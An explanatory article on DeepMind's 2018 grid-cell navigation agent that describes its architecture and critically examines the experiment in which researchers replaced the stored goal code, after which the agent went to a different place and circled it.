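# Manipulating goal codes in grid-cell navigation agents

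## What are grid cells, and why build an agent around them?

Grid cells are neurons whose activity tracks an animal's position. A grid-cell agent is a program that navigates a simulated space using a position code with a similar pattern. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind and University College London built such an agent in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. Each time the agent reached a goal, it stored its current position code as the goal code, which it then used to find its way back. When the team replaced the goal code with a code from another place the agent had visited, the agent went directly to that place and circled there, although no goal was present.

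### Neurons that signal position and heading

The agent's design follows a theory about mammalian brains that starts from recordings of single neurons in moving rats. Place cells, in the hippocampus, typically fire when the animal is in one particular place. Different cells fire in different places, so an observer who knows where each cell fires can tell from the active cells roughly where the animal is. Head-direction cells work more like a compass, each firing when the head points within a narrow range of angles. *Space in the brain* (Hartley, Lever and colleagues, 2014) lists both among the major types of spatial cell in the hippocampal formation (the hippocampus and the regions next to it), together with boundary cells and grid cells.

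The group that discovered grid cells in 2005 shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, according to the DeepMind article *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Kumaran and colleagues, 2018). Grid cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region that sends input to the hippocampus. Each cell fires when the animal is at any of many places, which form a regular triangular lattice across the whole floor. The lattices of neighbouring cells have the same spacing and orientation but are offset from one another. Cells further apart in the tissue belong to different groups, called modules, with different spacings. Known spacings range from about 25 cm to more than 3 m.

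One active grid cell leaves an animal's position ambiguous, since the animal could be at any point of the cell's lattice. Combining several modules removes most of this ambiguity, because very few places fit all their lattices at once. In *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*, Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008) calculated that twelve modules with spacings between 30 and 74 cm could give every position its own code over 2,000 m in each dimension, at a resolution of 6 cm, using some 50,000 neurons. An idealised place-cell code, with one preferred spot per cell, would need about ten billion neurons to cover the same area, and a rat's hippocampus has about a million. They did the calculation for one dimension and expected, but did not prove, that the result would carry over to two.

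An animal keeps such a code up to date partly by path integration, which means tracking its position by adding up its own movements. A rat can do this in the dark, though small errors accumulate until a familiar sight corrects them. Grid cells are a natural candidate for performing path integration because they fire at the same places whichever route the animal took to get there, and each module can update its share of the code from the movement signal independently of the others. Fiete and colleagues therefore proposed that the entorhinal cortex is where rats integrate their paths, but noted that nobody had yet tested whether the lattice persists without any outside cues.

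### A straight line to a remembered goal

The agent was meant to test a further proposal, that grid cells also support vector-based navigation, which means computing the direction and straight-line distance to a goal and steering by them. Bush, Barry and colleagues (2015), in *Using Grid Cells for Navigation*, describe this as the inverse of path integration. Path integration computes a new location from a known location and a movement, while vector-based navigation computes the movement between two known locations, which may cross ground the animal has never visited. On this theory, a further circuit compares the grid-cell pattern for the animal's current location with the pattern for the goal. For several of the circuits they worked out, Bush and colleagues therefore predict that the goal's pattern becomes active again while the animal is still far away and planning its route. Nobody had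 yet established whether grid cells do this.

A simpler scheme based on place cells would fail at long range. The animal would compare the goal's place-cell pattern with the current one and move to make them more alike. But once it is further from the goal than the width of the largest place field (the area in which a place cell fires), the two patterns have nothing in common, and a small step in any direction leaves their similarity at zero. Place fields also rearrange between environments, so the animal would have to relearn how patterns map onto directions in each new one. Grid cells of the same module keep their relative shifts in every environment, so a circuit that can read a vector out of grid patterns in one room should work in the next, which is most of the theory's appeal.

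Fiete and colleagues also raised a less ambitious possibility, that the rest of the brain might use a grid pattern only as a label, as a postcode can identify a street for someone who has no map. A label lets the animal recognise a place whose appearance has changed, or tell apart two places that look alike, but it gives no direction home over long distances. The brain would need dedicated circuitry to extract direction and distance from the pattern. They called this part of their paper speculative, and they did not know whether rats can do this over distances much longer than the lattice spacings. They added that the conversion may be unnecessary in enclosures about 2 m across, since nearby places have similar patterns at that scale. The square arenas of the 2018 work measured 2.2 m and 2.5 m a side, so success in them is weaker support for the long-range computation than success in a large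 space would be.

Direct evidence for the theory was hard to get because experimenters could record grid cells far more easily than they could control them. Damage to the hippocampal formation impairs vector navigation, but it does not separate the contribution of grid cells from that of the place cells beside them. The review *From A to Z* said it was unknown whether other brain structures can access the metric information in grid cells, and pointed to more targeted tools such as optogenetics, which switches chosen neurons on or off with light. Fiete and colleagues had already outlined the experiment they wanted. If the pattern of activity across the grid modules were shifted by the amount that corresponds to some displacement, the rat should behave as if it stood at the displaced location, and freeze if it had received foot shocks there. The experiment was not feasible in 2008, because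 grid cells with the same shift do not lie together in the tissue and no tool could pick them out. In 2015 Bush and colleagues still left it to future work to show whether vector navigation needs the entorhinal cortex, and in 2018 Banino and colleagues described experimental evidence for a direct role of grid cells in finding goals as "still lacking".

An artificial network removes the practical obstacle, because its builders can read the activity of every unit and set it to any value they like. The 2018 team replaced the stored code for the goal and left the code for the agent's current position alone. Fiete and colleagues had imagined a similar experiment, but they wanted to alter the code for the animal's current position. The 2018 team also had an engineering motive, since agents trained by deep reinforcement learning navigated much less well than mammals. If an agent with a grid-like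 code steers straight to goals, then such a code can serve that purpose in a network, and the theory has passed a test it could have failed. The result would not show whether rats navigate the same way.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action, and sometimes receives a numerical reward. In the 2018 tasks, the agent got 10 points each time it reached the goal. Training adjusts the weights of the agent's network (the strengths of its connections) to make actions that lead to more reward more likely. Supervised learning differs in that the trainer supplies the correct output for every input, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Some parts of the grid-cell agent are trained by reinforcement learning and others by supervised learning.

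The part that learns from reward is an actor–critic learner, which has two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each available action, and this assignment of probabilities is the agent's policy. The critic gives a value estimate, a prediction of the reward the agent will still collect, with later rewards discounted. Training compares the critic's estimate with what happened over the next *n* steps:

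R̂ₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

Here *r* is the reward at each step, V(sₜ₊ₙ) is the critic's estimate for the situation *n* steps later, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the squared difference between R̂ₜ and V(sₜ), and the actor's weights to make actions with better returns more probable. Because of discounting, an accurate critic will tend to give higher values closer to the goal. For example, if γ were 0.99, a 10-point goal would add about 9.0 to the value from 10 steps away and about 3.7 from 100 steps away.

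One recurrent network, the policy network, produces both outputs, and its inputs include the current code and the goal code. A recurrent network receives its own activity from the previous step along with each new input, so earlier events can affect what it does now. Banino and colleagues used a type called long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries an internal state from step to step and uses learned gates to control how much of that state it keeps, overwrites and passes on. Path integration needs some memory of this kind because speed and turning at a single moment are not enough to determine where the agent is.

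### The first stage: a network that tracks its own position

Before introducing an agent or a goal, the team trained an LSTM to integrate paths, using simulated movements of a rat foraging in a 2.2 m by 2.2 m square arena. The network received the rat's true position and heading only at the start of each path, to set its initial state. At every step, it received the rat's forward speed and the sine and cosine of its turning velocity, and had to predict the activity of a set of place cells and head-direction cells.

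These target cells were synthetic. Each place cell had a centre μᵢ, which the team drew at random before training, and its activity at position *x* was

cᵢ = exp(−‖x − μᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − μⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

so that a cell was most active when the rat stood near its centre, and the activities of all the cells summed to one. The width σ was the same for every cell. The head-direction cells followed the same idea with angles in place of positions. Since the program always had the simulated rat's true position and heading, it could compute the correct answer at every step, and this is what made the training supervised.

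The LSTM had 128 units and fed into a layer of 512 linear units, whose activity is just a weighted sum of their inputs. The network made its predictions from this linear layer. During training, the team applied dropout to the layer, silencing each unit with a probability of one half at each time step, so the network could not rely on any particular unit and had to spread information about position across many of them.

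After paths of 15 seconds, the trained network's mean error was 16 cm, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network. Banino and colleagues then mapped the average activity of each unit in the linear layer over the floor of the arena, as physiologists do with neurons. They gave each map a standard gridness score, which measures how well a map matches itself under the rotations that leave a triangular lattice unchanged, and compared the scores with those of maps in which they had shuffled the patches of activity at random. By this test, 129 of the 512 units (25.2%) were grid-like. Their spacings ranged from 28 to 115 cm and clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm. Each of these is about one and a half times the one before, a ratio within the range reported for rodents. Another 10.2% of the units resembled head-direction cells, and 8.7% resembled cells that fire along walls. Although most of the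 units were not grid-like, Banino and colleagues call the activity of the whole layer a "grid code", which they say is for brevity.

The share of grid-like units was stable across 100 retrainings from different random starting points, averaging 23% with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. In a circular arena it was 21.9%. The training targets contained no lattice, so the team had not put the pattern in by hand. The pattern did depend on the training setup, though, and no grid-like units appeared without dropout. Researchers dispute why such units emerge. Banino and colleagues note in their article for DeepMind that a network Cueva and Wei published at about the same time developed rectangular lattices in a square arena.

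The grid-like units came from this supervised training and not from reward, which the first stage did not include. In the complete agent, the position network kept learning from the same supervised error, with noisy velocities and occasional visual information as inputs, and 21.4% of the units in its linear layer were grid-like. The team kept its training separate from that of the actor–critic learner, so no error signal from reward changed its weights. Reward could affect the position code only indirectly, by influencing where the agent travelled, because the position network trained on recordings of those travels.

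## How does the agent store a goal and steer towards it?

Whenever the agent reaches the goal, a fixed rule copies its current position code. A network that has learned from reward then receives this copy at every later step. Banino and colleagues first tried this setup in a simulated Morris water maze, a test in which a rat swims in a pool until it finds a hidden platform, then has to find it again from other starting points.

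### One episode from start to finish

The arena is 2.5 m square and contains one coloured cue. Outside it stand several buildings, which the program draws as if they were infinitely far away, so that they indicate direction but not distance. Before each episode the program chooses a new place for the goal, moves and recolours the cue, and changes the textures of the floor and walls, but it leaves the buildings as they were. An episode lasts 5,400 steps, about 90 seconds of simulated time, and goes as follows:

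1. The program puts the agent at a random point in the central 1.5 m by 1.5 m of the arena. The goal code consists of zeros, because the agent has not yet reached the goal in this episode.
2. The agent searches. Nothing visible marks the goal, so the agent has to come upon it.
3. On arrival the agent gets 10 points, and the program copies the activity of the position network's linear layer (the position layer) at that moment. The copy becomes the goal code.
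4. The program moves the agent to another random location, a jump that the team calls teleportation. The goal code stays as it was.
5. The agent makes its way back to the goal. Each arrival brings another 10 points, a new copy that replaces the old one, and another jump, until the time runs out.

The agent wanders on its first journey to the goal in an episode, then typically goes straight there from wherever it restarts. In their supplement, Banino and colleagues report an average of 289 points per episode, or about 29 arrivals, roughly one every three seconds. Because the goal moves between episodes, the agent could not score this well by memorising one location during training. It has to use information from a single visit, which the goal code is meant to provide.

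### Keeping the current code accurate

The stored code is useful only if the agent also has a good estimate of its current position. The position network received the true starting position in the first stage, but now its internal state starts at zero, and it has to estimate the agent's position from what the agent sees.

This information comes from a vision module, which is a convolutional network, a type suited to images. The team trained it by supervised learning to predict the activity of the place cells and head-direction cells from the current view. Its predictions reach the position network on an average of only 5% of steps. On the other steps, the program replaces them with zeros, so the position network has to rely on its noisy velocity signals. Banino and colleagues intended this to resemble an animal's occasional, imperfect glimpses of a landmark. The position network still tracked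 the agent well, with a mean error of 12 cm after 15 seconds, compared with 88 cm for an untrained network.

Teleportation is the hardest part for this system because the agent cannot track the jump by adding up velocities. The position network had to learn to reset itself from the visual input. If that input arrives on one step in twenty, the agent may spend several steps in its new location while its current code still matches the old location, which was the goal.

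### What the policy network receives

The policy network, an LSTM with 256 units, controls the agent's movements. At every step it receives five inputs:

| Input | What it contains | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Image features | A summary of the current view | An image network that learns from reward |
| Reward | The points the agent has just received | The environment |
| Previous action | What the agent did one step earlier | The policy network's own output |
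| Current code | The present activity of the 256 units in the position layer | The position network |
| Goal code | The activity of the same units at the last arrival, or zeros | The copying rule |

From these it produces the value estimate and a probability for each of six actions, which let the agent turn in small increments or accelerate forwards, backwards or sideways.

The image features come from a second convolutional network, which has the same design as the vision module but its own weights. It sends information to the policy network at every step, so the 5% limit applies only to the position network. The agent could therefore be using vision as well as the two position codes when it returns to the goal.

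A goal code reflects the direction the agent was facing when it arrived, as well as the goal's location. This is because the agent's position layer, like the larger layer of the first stage, includes units that resemble head-direction cells and border cells. If the agent reaches the same goal once from the north and once from the south, it will store two somewhat different codes. The heading at arrival doesn't affect where the goal is, so the policy network has to learn to steer correctly despite this difference.

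In the current code, by contrast, heading is useful because the direction to a goal is allocentric (fixed relative to the room, like a compass bearing), whereas the agent's actions are relative to its own body. If the goal lies to the north-east, the agent must turn right when it faces north and left when it faces east. Bush and colleagues make the same point about animals, in which some other part of the brain would have to convert the bearing into a movement. In the agent, the head-direction units of the current code can supply the heading for this conversion.

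### What the designers built and what training added

The designers hand-coded the whole storage mechanism. They chose which event triggers the copying, which layer the program copies, and which input carries the copy to the policy network. They also set this input to zeros until the agent first reached the goal. Training could not change any of these choices, and the agent never had to learn to record its position when it reached a goal.

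The program gives the policy network the same goal code, a list of 256 numbers, at every step until the agent next reaches the goal and a new code replaces it. The article for DeepMind by Banino and colleagues describes the agent as retrieving the code from memory before it sets off, but the agent they built has no separate retrieval step.

The policy network learned what to do with those numbers through training. Its weights are random at the start, so the goal code has no sensible effect on the agent's movements. Training ran for a billion steps, with 32 copies of the learner working in parallel. The goal is somewhere else in every episode, so no fixed route earns many points on average. The network earns more by moving the agent in a way that depends on both the current code and the goal code. Researchers call this a goal-conditioned policy, meaning one that takes a description of the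 goal as an input and acts to reach it. A real location is very unlikely to produce a code of all zeros, so the policy network can learn to search when it receives one.

The team trained the position network separately, so reward could not reshape the codes to make this task easier. If the two codes contain a vector to the goal, the policy network had to learn to extract it.

### How two codes could yield a displacement

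The theory that the team set out to test includes a method for extracting it. The method is easiest to follow on a straight track, where grid cells fire at regular intervals. Fiete and colleagues use an example with two modules, whose periods are 3 and 4 units. Each module encodes only the phase of a position, which is the remainder after dividing the position by the period. The pair of phases starts at (0, 0) and does not repeat until position 12, so the two modules together can distinguish 12 positions.

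Suppose that the agent is at position 2 and the goal is at position 9.

- Position 2 has the phases (2, 2), because 2 is smaller than either period.
- Position 9 has the phases (0, 1), because 9 is a multiple of 3 and is one more than a multiple of 4.
- Subtracting the current phases from the goal phases gives 0 − 2 = −2, which is equivalent to 1 when the count repeats every 3, and 1 − 2 = −1, which is equivalent to 3 when the count repeats every 4.

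The displacement must therefore leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so it could be 1, 4, 7 or 10. It must also leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so it could be 3, 7 or 11. The only number from 0 to 11 on both lists is 7, which is the distance from 2 to 9.

Each module does its own subtraction, without the borrowing between columns that ordinary subtraction can require. A few modules can also cover a large range. Fiete and colleagues show that the phases of five modules, with periods of 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19, identify every whole number up to 1,007,759.

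The small example shows two difficulties. For the return journey, from 9 to 2, the differences are 2 and 1, which fit a displacement of 5 as well as one of −7. Five steps forward from position 9 would end at 14, beyond the end of the track, so a circuit must rule out such answers to choose the right direction. Small errors can also have large effects. If noise changed the second difference in the outward journey from 3 to 2, the only displacement that fits would be 10 instead of 7. Fiete and colleagues suggest that real grid cells could cope with such errors because they have far more distinct codes than a rat's range requires, and could use the spare capacity for error correction.

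Real spacings are not whole numbers, and Bush and colleagues give a general form of the calculation. For every module *i*,

d = sᵢ (Δpᵢ / 2π + nᵢ)

where *d* is the displacement, sᵢ is the module's spacing, Δpᵢ is the difference in phase between the goal and the current position, expressed as an angle, and nᵢ is the unknown number of whole cycles that lie between them. In the example above the modules completed two cycles and one cycle, since 7 = 2 × 3 + 1 and 7 = 1 × 4 + 3. Bush and colleagues also work through spacings of 50, 30 and 20 cm and a goal 75 cm away. The three modules then differ by a half, a half and three quarters of a cycle, and the task is to find the one distance within range that produces all three fractions. With noisy phases no distance will fit exactly. The solution is to plot each module's phase difference, including its whole cycles, against 1/sᵢ and find the straight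 line through the origin that fits best. Its slope is 2πd. In two dimensions the same calculation along two axes of the lattice gives both distance and direction.

They propose several circuits that could make this comparison. In some, dedicated cells respond to particular combinations of phase differences and give the answer at once. Another circuit simulates movement away from the current position along each axis until the phases match those of the goal, so distant goals take longer to find. All of these are theoretical designs for a brain. Banino and colleagues wrote that they expected the policy network to make the comparison, but they did not program any of these methods into it, and none of their tests identified the method it learned.

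There are other ways to get a direction from such codes. Yu, Behrens and Burgess (2020), in *Prediction and Generalisation over Directed Actions by Grid Cells*, treat grid patterns as sums of plane waves over the environment and ask which heading makes it most probable that the agent will reach the goal, with later arrivals counting for less:

θ* = arg max_θ Σⱼ exp[2πi (x_G − x₀)·kⱼ] / (1 − γDⱼ exp[2πi v_θ·kⱼ])

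Here x₀ and x_G are the current position and the goal, and kⱼ gives the direction and frequency of wave *j*. The numerator contains the phase difference between the two places, as in the remainder method. The denominator describes what happens to that wave if the agent keeps moving in direction θ with velocity v_θ, where Dⱼ reflects random spreading and γ is a discount factor. The calculation gives only a heading and doesn't need to determine how many whole cycles lie between the agent and the goal. Yu and colleagues note that a flexible function approximator could replace the formula in large spaces. The policy network is such an approximator, so it could in principle have learned something similar.

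The agent could also have learned something much less general, such as which way to go for each region of this one arena. The centres of the place cells stayed fixed throughout training, so a given spot had a similar code from one episode to the next. Over a billion steps, the policy network received many combinations of current and goal codes, and it might have learned to interpolate between them. This is plausible because the arena is small. If the agent's grid-like units had spacings like those of the first-stage network, where the widest cluster was around 106 cm, at most two full cycles of that cluster would fit along a wall.

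### Training without the goal code

Whatever the method, the agent depends heavily on the goal code. A version trained without it averaged 123.22 points per episode, and a plain reinforcement learner with neither position code averaged 112.06. The difference between these two averages is about a fifth of the typical variation in score between episodes. The full agent scored 289 points in the supplement's separate comparison, more than twice either average.

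The version without the goal code still had the current code and a recurrent network that could carry information from step to step. In principle, it could have learned to keep its own record of the code at the goal, but its score suggests that it got little use from any such record. The current code helped the agent very little without the goal code, so much of the agent's success came from the designers' copying rule.

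The result shows that the goal code is critical for returning to the goal quickly. This is a weaker claim than the one Banino and colleagues make in the supplement, where they conclude that the code is critical for vector-based navigation. If an agent used the code to look up a direction in a learned table, its performance would drop just as much without it. The team also trained the agent in this experiment without the code from the start, so the experiment does not show what happens when an agent that has learned to use the code suddenly loses it. The replacement experiment, which gave a trained agent a fake goal code, comes closer to testing that.

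### Distance and direction inside the policy network

If the policy network computes a vector, its activity should contain the distance and direction to the goal. The team looked for both with a decoder, a separate statistical model that predicts a quantity from the activity of a network's units. They recorded the policy network in 200 episodes, starting just after the agent had first reached the goal and jumped to a new location. They skipped the first eight steps, to let the agent work out where it was, and took four samples per episode from steps 9 to 21. At this point the agent has a goal code but has had no chance to learn a route by practice, so a vector should be most useful.

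The decoder was a ridge regression. It predicts a quantity *y* as a weighted sum of the units' activities *h*, plus a constant, and chooses the weights *w* to minimise

Σ (y − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights, which keeps the decoder from fitting chance patterns in the data. The team chose the penalty size, λ, by testing 30 values on held-out episodes. They fitted the decoder only to samples from after step 21, then tested it on the early samples. For direction, which is circular, they predicted the sine and cosine separately and averaged the two results. They measured success by the correlation *r* between the predicted and true values.

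Distance and direction were easier to decode from the grid-cell agent than from the place-cell agent, which receives the true activity of place cells and head-direction cells instead of the position layer's codes. The correlation was higher by 0.17 for distance (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.24) and by 0.22 for direction (0.18 to 0.26). In a maze of several rooms, these differences grew to 0.44 and 0.52. In the same maze, the grid-cell agent's correlations were higher than the plain reinforcement learner's by 0.57 for distance and 0.66 for direction.

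The team then tested whether the decoded quantities were related to behaviour by comparing the decoder's error in each episode with how accurately the agent headed for the goal over the next several steps. The supplement reports a correlation of r = 0.22 for both distance and direction, but the confidence intervals it gives, −0.32 to −0.09 and −0.38 to −0.15, both exclude +0.22. The most likely explanation is a missing minus sign, because −0.22 falls within both intervals and larger decoding errors should go with less accurate movement. If so, the relation is in the expected direction but weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation.

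A weak link of this kind could also arise without the agent using the decoded quantities. If the position network locates the agent poorly after a jump, the policy network receives a poor current code. Decoding and steering will then both get worse, whatever computation connects the code to the action. Testing whether the agent uses the decoded direction would require changing that direction inside the policy network and observing where the agent goes, and the team reports no such experiment.

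The finding about direction is still more informative than the one about distance. The actor only has to produce movements relative to the agent's body, so its output doesn't require a bearing relative to the room, but the decoder could find one. The distance finding is less surprising because the policy network also has to estimate value, and in an open arena a good estimate depends on distance.

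### The value map

Discounting ties the value estimate to distance. Ignoring the time limit, suppose that the agent needs *n* steps to reach the goal, and that V̄ is the average value of the random locations to which it then jumps. The value of its present location is roughly

V ≈ γⁿ (10 + V̄)

The team set γ to 0.99, so each step lowers the value by 1%. If the agent travels straight to the goal at a steady speed, the number of steps, *n*, is proportional to the straight-line distance, and the value estimate will peak at the goal and fall evenly in all directions. A single linear unit computes the critic's estimate from the policy network. Any agent that learned to predict its rewards well in an open arena would therefore carry information about distance that a linear decoder can find, regardless of how it learned to steer.

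Banino and colleagues drew a value map for a harder case, a maze of several rooms where the goal is a visible object and doors open and close at random each time the agent reaches the goal. They trained the agent in mazes 2.7 m square, then fixed its weights and put it in a maze 2.7 m by 4.25 m. In their example map, the value estimate approximates the straight-line distance to the goal, including in areas beyond the size of the training mazes.

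This pattern is stronger evidence in a maze with walls than it would be in an open arena. The reward the agent can expect depends on how far it has to walk, and a point just behind a wall may be close to the goal in a straight line but a long walk away. An estimate that follows straight-line distance therefore suggests that the policy network uses the geometry of the agent's and goal's positions. It is also a sensible guess when the doors keep changing, since the walking distance from a given point changes with them. The pattern beyond the old boundary is evidence against a table of directions learned for one enclosure, because such a table would have no entries there. The support is limited because the map comes from one example maze, with the agent that had scored best in the smaller mazes, and the team gave no figure for how closely the values follow straight-line distance.

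## What happened when the goal code was replaced?

Banino and colleagues present the goal-code replacement as the first of four lines of evidence that the agent navigates by vectors. In this experiment, unlike in the decoding analysis, they changed one of the policy network's inputs and observed where the agent went.

### The procedure

The team took an agent that had finished training in the 2.5 m square arena and froze its weights, so that it could learn nothing more. They ran it in the same arena for 5,400 steps, the length of an ordinary episode:

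1. The agent found the hidden goal and returned to it from new starting points until it had reached it six times. Up to then, the goal code was the true one.
2. After the sixth arrival, the team chose at random a point that the agent had visited and took the position layer's activity at that point. This was the fake goal code.
3. They gave the policy network the fake goal code in place of the true one.
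4. The agent followed a direct path to the chosen point and circled it.

The team described no other change in the methods. The current code still followed the agent's real position, and the walls, floor and coloured cue looked the same as in the first six journeys. The team ran this test only in the open arena, not in the mazes where they studied shortcuts.

The agent averages about 29 arrivals per episode, so the first six would take roughly 1,100 steps, or a little more because the first search is the longest. That leaves around 4,000 steps, over a minute of simulated time, in which an undisturbed agent would reach the goal about 20 more times.

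The fake goal code was an ordinary input in most respects. The same layer had produced it in the same arena, and the copying rule could have stored almost the same numbers in an episode where the goal was at the place it represented. The unusual part was pairing it with a recurrent memory of six arrivals at a different place.

### What the goal code is sufficient for

Banino and colleagues conclude that the goal code provides "sufficient information to enable the agent to navigate to an arbitrary location". Their claim is that changing the goal code alone is enough to change the agent's destination. To get there, the agent still needs a current code to compare with the goal code and a policy network trained to use the goal code.

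Since the agent went to the other place when its goal code was replaced, the content of the code must matter. The earlier comparison, in which agents trained without a goal code scored far lower, did not show this. The code could have worked only as a switch, with zeros meaning that the agent had not yet found the goal, and any other numbers meaning that it had and should stop exploring and find its way back by memory or sight. Removing such a switch could also lower the score. But replacing one set of non-zero numbers with another would have left the switch on, and the agent would have gone back to the true goal.

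The evidence for "arbitrary" is less direct, because the published example shows only one fake destination. But the agent also scored well in ordinary episodes, where the goal was in a new place each time, so it must be able to use codes from many places. Together, these results make it likely that a code from almost any point in this arena would work. They provide little evidence about places outside the arena, or about activity patterns that the position layer has never produced.

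Other navigation models can also change course when their destination code changes. *Navigating with grid and place cells in cluttered environments* describes a hand-built model with two populations of grid cells, one for the current location and one for the destination. This model is designed to switch its destination between subgoals during a journey, whereas the 2018 agent's policy network had to learn to change course when its goal code changed.

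### The comparison with the water maze

Banino and colleagues compare the circling to how rodents behave in probe trials of the Morris water maze, which test whether an animal remembers where the hidden platform was. After several days of training, the experimenter removes the platform and lets the animal swim. An animal that remembers the location tends to search around it.

*A Novel Ashwagandha (Withania somnifera) Formulation Mitigates Sleep Deprivation-Induced Cognitive Impairment*, a study of a plant extract in rats, describes a typical procedure. The rats trained for five days in a pool with a platform 10 cm across, 1.5 cm below the surface. For the probe trial, the researchers removed the platform, put each rat in the centre of the pool and recorded how much of the next 60 seconds it spent near where the platform had been. A similar study in mice, *Neuroprotective synergy of curcumin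 and Glycyrrhiza glabra in an alzheimer's model*, measured how often each animal crossed the platform's former location and what share of its time it spent in that quarter of the pool. The baseline for that share is roughly 25%, the time an animal would spend there if it swam evenly around the pool.

The resemblance to the agent is in the searching. What the experimenters changed was different:

| | Probe trial | Replaced goal code |
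|---|---|---|
| What the experimenter changes | The world, by removing the platform | The stored code |
| What stays the same | The animal's memory | The location of the goal |
| Where the search happens | Where the platform used to be | Where the fake code came from |
| Earlier reward at that place | Yes, throughout training | None in that episode, unless the random point lay at the goal |

In a probe trial, the rat has an accurate record of where the platform was, but the platform is no longer there. Replacing the goal code changes the agent's record and leaves its environment the same. The probe trial therefore shows that the rat has learned a location, while the replacement shows which of the agent's inputs determines where it goes. The replacement does not settle whether that input is best described as a memory, a belief or a target.

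Replacing the goal code is in one respect more informative than the probe trial with rats. A rat might return to the old site because it has come to associate the view from there with escape. The agent had not been rewarded at the fake location during the run, so past rewards cannot explain why it went there. A closer copy of the probe trial would have removed the goal and kept the true goal code, but the team reports no such trial.

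### Explanations that the result rules out

The agent was not replaying a fixed route. Each journey began at a new random point, so a fixed sequence of movements would have been a poor way to reach even the true goal. It also would not have taken the agent to a place that had never been its destination in that run.

The policy network's recurrent state could have kept some trace of the true goal from the six earlier arrivals, and any such trace would have conflicted with the new goal code. The agent followed the code, so it was also not relying mainly on its memory of the true goal.

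The replacement code probably had only a weak memory of the original goal to override. Recurrent memory did little even for the version trained without a goal code, and an agent that receives the code at every step has even less to gain from remembering the goal. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if a goal code conflicted with a good memory of the goal.

The agent might also have navigated by sight, if it had learned during its six visits what the goal's surroundings looked like. In the published example, however, it did not return to those surroundings. In a separate test, the agent scored equally well with and without the distant buildings outside the arena, so it did not need those landmarks to do the task.

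The result does not rule out a learned table of directions, because the fake goal code came from inside the arena where the agent trained.

### Why the agent circled

The training task gives good reason to expect the circling. During training, the goal stayed in one place for the whole episode, so a stored code was never out of date. The agent therefore had no occasion to learn to give up on a code and search elsewhere. This explanation is an inference from the task, and the team did not test it.

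Training may even have taught the agent to search near the coded place. Its position estimate was imperfect, so it would sometimes have arrived slightly to one side of the goal, and the best response would have been to keep looking nearby. With a fake goal code, the same habit would keep the agent near an empty spot.

Circling could also come from steering alone. *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning* presents a model that turns the difference between two grid codes into a movement:

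a = W(s* − ŝ)

Here s* is the grid code of the goal, ŝ is that of the current location, and W is a learned matrix that converts the difference into a combination of basic actions. When the agent is away from the goal, the movement points towards it. If the agent overshoots, the difference changes sign and the movement points back. An agent with some momentum could loop around the goal indefinitely, and the 2018 agent's actions do accelerate it rather than move it by fixed amounts. The formula does not include reward, so a missing reward would not affect the movement.

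The policy network may compute something quite different. It also receives the latest reward as an input, so in principle it could have learned to leave when it didn't get the expected points. The example shows that a persistent search and repeated overshooting would look much alike from above, so circling by itself is weak evidence that the agent predicted a reward at the fake location.

### What the team did not report

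The published evidence is a drawing of one path to the fake goal, next to several paths to the real one. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports how many runs there were, how often the agent reached the fake location, or how close it came. The methods refer to "an agent" and a single run of 5,400 steps. The team trained 60 copies of each type of agent, with different settings and random starting points, and does not say which copy it used here.

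Banino and colleagues report much fuller statistics for other tests in the same part of the supplement. For the tests in which they silenced part of the goal code, they give average scores over 100 episodes, effect sizes and confidence intervals. In the journal's reporting checklist, where they describe how they verified their findings, they list the 100 retrainings of the position network and the many copies of each agent used for the performance scores, but they do not mention the fake goal code.

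How strongly a success supports a real effect depends on the number of runs. If a fake goal code merely made the agent settle at a random spot, the agent would have about a 3% chance of landing within 25 cm of the intended place, because a circle of that radius covers about 3% of the arena. A success on the first attempt would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the code guided the agent. If the team had made 20 attempts and published the best, however, the chance of at least one such match by luck would be nearly one half. Nothing suggests that they did this, and the agent's ordinary performance makes a real effect much more likely than luck. But the published example can't show how reliable the effect is.

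Several details of the run are missing as well:

- **The value estimate.** The team could have recorded whether this estimate rose as the agent approached the fake location and whether it fell when no reward came. They report neither.
- **The length of the circling.** The agent might have circled for the rest of the run or left after a few seconds. The number of points it earned after the replacement would have given some indication.
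- **The copying rule.** If the rule was still active and the agent happened to cross the real goal, the true code would have replaced the fake one and ended the manipulation. If the team had switched the rule off, the agent would have jumped to a new starting point with the fake code still in place. They do not say which arrangement they used.

The team also does not report testing other kinds of code. A scrambled code, with the same 256 numbers in a different order, would probably match no place in the arena. If the agent still ran to some spot and circled, it would be circling in response to a wide range of inputs, and the code would determine only the spot. A code from a place the agent had never visited would test whether the policy network can use unfamiliar codes. This test would need a larger space, or a part of the arena kept closed until testing, because the agent must have covered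 nearly all of the square arena's floor during training.

### Attempts to reproduce the agent

Other researchers cannot simply rerun the experiment, because Banino and colleagues did not release the code for the reinforcement learning agent, which according to them uses proprietary components. They say they describe all experiments and agents "in sufficient detail to allow independent replication". They built their tasks on DeepMind Lab, a publicly available platform for simulated 3D environments, and list two multi-room tasks as part of its latest release. They do not list the square arena, which they call a custom environment, alongside these tasks, so anyone repeating the replacement test may have to rebuild the arena as well as the agent.

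No one appears to have published a reconstruction of the full agent or a repeat of the replacement test. The closest work mostly concerns the position network, whose code the team promised to release. *GridTorch released* (2020) announced a version of that network in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. This version makes the position network easier to study but doesn't include an agent that moves towards a goal.

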